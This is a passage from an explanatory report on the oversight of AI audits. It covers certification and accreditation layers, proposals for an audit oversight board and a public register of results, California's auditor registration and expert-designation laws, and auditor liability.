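Back-checks raise the question of who checks the people doing them. The accounting scholar Michael Power called this a "regress of mistrust". People who don't trust a company ask for an auditor, then need a reason to trust the auditor, so they ask for somebody to supervise the auditor, and so on. Each layer also tends to be further from the original work. The auditor reads the retailer's file, the supervisor reads the auditor's file on the retailer, and neither may look at an applicant's résumé.

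Certification of AI management systems has several such layers. If the retailer wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described earlier, it hires a certification body. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, the certification body must manage threats to its impartiality and may not sell consultancy on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including on auditors' competence.

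An accreditation body then assesses the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work. UKAS does this in the United Kingdom, and ANAB is one of the bodies that do it in the United States. Accreditation bodies review one another under international agreements. EU law gives each member state a single national accreditation body, which must not make a profit or compete with certification bodies.

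Because of that last rule, a certification body in the EU can't pressure its national accreditor by threatening to move to a cheaper one in another country, except in limited circumstances. But the retailer still chooses and pays its own certification body. Accreditation can expose a certifier that often breaks the rules, but it is less likely to reveal that the certifier gave one client the benefit of the doubt. Certifiers can also issue certificates without accreditation, so a reader should check whether the certifier is accredited.

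AI audits need evidence at the end of the chain that an outsider can check, such as original decisions that a regulator or researcher can count again. Adding more layers of auditors is not enough on its own. In Gujarat, the auditors were already certified, and a fresh measurement by someone the plant had not hired exposed them.

### Proposals for an oversight system

Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields including finance, health and environmental protection. In every scheme where the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor had to be accredited. Every scheme also gave auditors access to confidential information, which AI auditors often struggle to get. The researchers warn that an audit may be no better than a company checking itself if the auditee selects and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little afterwards.

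One proposal is an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. Its main model is the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Congress created the PCAOB after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as audits. A board for AI audits could set standards, discipline auditors, and decide whether to ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

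The board could also make auditors rotate between clients, but the evidence for this is mixed. A new auditor may notice problems the old one had stopped seeing, but lacks the old one's knowledge of the client. Gujarat had a three-year limit on auditing the same client and still had widespread false reporting, so rotation is not enough where the client still picks the replacement.

Raji and colleagues would rather have a professional organisation accredit auditors than have the government license them. Studies of licensing for accountants, dentists and teachers found little consistent effect on quality, and licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work. Raji and colleagues would also let law firms, journalists and public-interest groups qualify, because giving access only to academics would favour questions of academic interest.

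Accredited auditors would get protected access to systems and data, if necessary through an interface that keeps the model secret. They would have some legal protection for properly conducted work, but could lose their credentials for misusing a company's data. This would help researchers like those whose accounts Facebook disabled, as well as paid auditors, who now see only what the client agrees to show them.

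Finally, the researchers want a register of audit results, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers. If a company had to register every audit it started, it could no longer commission three and publish only the best one. The researchers suggest that some findings could remain confidential, as at the PCAOB, which withholds certain criticisms of an audit firm if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems, but their clients may not learn about them in the meantime.

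*Who Audits the Auditors* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. The researchers identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or related work, surveyed 152 of the people and interviewed 10 industry leaders. They recommend compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings for peer review, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly with accreditation. Raji co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is less surprising than it might look.

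Making audits compulsory would strengthen the auditor's position a little, because a client could no longer threaten to skip the audit, though it could still threaten to hire a different auditor. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also want the people most at risk of harm to take part in the audit, and companies to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. A disabled applicant who helped set the scope might ask about the upload page that doesn't work with her screen reader, which the retailer and its auditor may not have considered.

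Other researchers put more weight on who writes the standards. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. Farley and Lansang want the government to require audits and oversee the professionals who conduct them.

### California's registration law

California has adopted some of these ideas. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Assembly Bill 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and Senate Bill 813 creates an official designation for expert auditors.

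The registration law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. These are close to process audits. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts such an audit must register with the Government Operations Agency, which must have the public registry running by then.

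It is unclear whether the definition covers bias audits. California's employment rules ban discriminatory hiring tools but do not require employers to test them. An employer could therefore argue that its testing procedure is not "necessary" for compliance, and that an auditor who checks it doesn't need to register. The agency can issue regulations, which may settle this.

Registered auditors must describe their procedures, the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They must also follow these rules on conflicts of interest:

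- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a bias-testing procedure that it designed for the client.
- Individuals may not look for or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit.
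- An auditor may not assign somebody who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with significant responsibility for the matter under audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit. Under the final version, the auditor can't negotiate a job during the audit, but the retailer can offer one the day after the work ends, so the auditor may still hope for an offer while doing the audit.

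Licensed accountants and their firms can meet the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplication because those standards already cover conflicts of interest. The arrangement may also give large accounting firms an advantage over small AI specialists, who will have to set up new procedures.

Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the registry, or retaliate against those who do. This protects a junior auditor who reports a boss for ignoring a false document. The law gives no new protection to an analyst at the retailer who tells the auditor about a hidden test, though general employment law may protect the analyst.

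The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. The law sets no fines of its own.

The auditor's report must explain the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in the evidence or access. Such an explanation would have helped readers of the HireVue audit. But the auditor has to give the report only to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The public will therefore learn from the registry who the auditors are and how they say they work, but not what they found. The law also lets the auditee choose the auditor, and includes nothing like Gujarat's back-checks.

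### California's expert designation

Under the text of Senate Bill 813 in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether they are free from the control of the companies they assess. It must also consider their payment terms, because they may accept market-rate fees but not fees that depend on the result.

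The first version of the bill would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to those companies. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The company can show the judge its audit, but the injured person's lawyer can ask who paid for it and what the auditor did not see.

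Neither law makes bias audits compulsory. Senate Bill 813 explicitly says nobody has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or use AI. Assembly Bill 1405 regulates auditors, but companies hire one only if another law requires it or they choose to. Illinois passed an audit requirement in July 2026, but it applies to developers of the most advanced AI models and concerns safety.

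Supporters see registration as groundwork for future audit requirements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records their arguments about an earlier draft. The bill's author compared AI audits to financial audits, which reduce risk in capital markets. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said a registry would help businesses find qualified auditors. TechEquity Action argued that independent audits might have caught errors in automated systems that wrongly denied people benefits.

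The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft bill, saying the field lacked objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. Its representative called it "premature" and warned legislators that registering auditors before such standards existed would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, made a similar argument and preferred impact assessments, which companies usually do themselves.

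The Chamber had a point about standards. Lawmakers conceded that appropriate ones may not be available, since the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But waiting has a drawback too, because companies already buy AI audits and quote them in their marketing. A registry would at least make auditors state publicly which standards they use. The more serious risk is that clients will treat a registration number as a sign of quality. The law requires the number on every advertisement for a covered audit, while the warning that the state does not endorse the auditor appears on the agency's website.

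Auditors also have an interest in these rules. BABL AI announced its support for the registration bill on its website (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). A register could keep out careless competitors and make it easier to pass laws that require companies to buy the services the firm sells.

### The market and the threat of lawsuits

Most demand for AI audits is still voluntary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) attributes the industry's direction largely to traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital. An auditor that has promised its investors rapid growth will find it particularly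 hard to turn clients away.

Small auditors can also depend heavily on a single client. Under international ethics rules for accountants, getting more than 15% of fees from one listed client for two years in a row counts as a threat to a firm's independence. An AI auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% from each. An oversight board could require auditors to disclose such dependence, so that readers know how much income the auditor stood to lose by failing the client.

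An auditor's good reputation can counter the pressure to please a paying client. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from Gujarat that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. This works when the client needs to convince a sceptical reader. A vendor selling hiring software to a cautious bank, for example, may want a strict auditor. An employer that only has to post a summary on its website has little reason to pay extra for one.

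Liability could discourage auditors from passing a system carelessly. The client can usually sue for breach of contract, but a client that wanted an easy pass has no reason to. Outsiders who rely on the audit have a harder time suing. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money after relying on accounts that an accounting firm had wrongly certified. The court refused to hold the firm liable to the lender for ordinary negligence, because a single mistake could then expose auditors to unlimited claims. It did allow a claim for fraud.

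US states now differ on how far an auditor's duty of care extends. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1992, in *Bily v. Arthur Young*, that auditors generally owe this duty only to their clients, but that outsiders whom a report was meant to influence can sue if it misleads them. If courts treated AI auditors the same way, an employer that bought hiring software because of a misleading audit report might have a claim. A rejected applicant probably would not, because she never saw the report and so could not have relied on it.

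A European case about breast implants shows how this can leave injured people unprotected. The French manufacturer PIP secretly filled implants with industrial silicone while the German firm TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. Whether patients could claim compensation from a careless certifier depended on national law.

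The same rule would work poorly for process audits of AI, because a company can leave failed tests out of the file so that the auditor sees no evidence of a problem. Legislators could instead make auditors liable when they skip specified checks, such as tracing a sample of test data to the original applications. Strict liability for every biased decision would go too far, since even a careful auditor can't guarantee fair outcomes, and few firms would take on the work or be able to get insurance for it.
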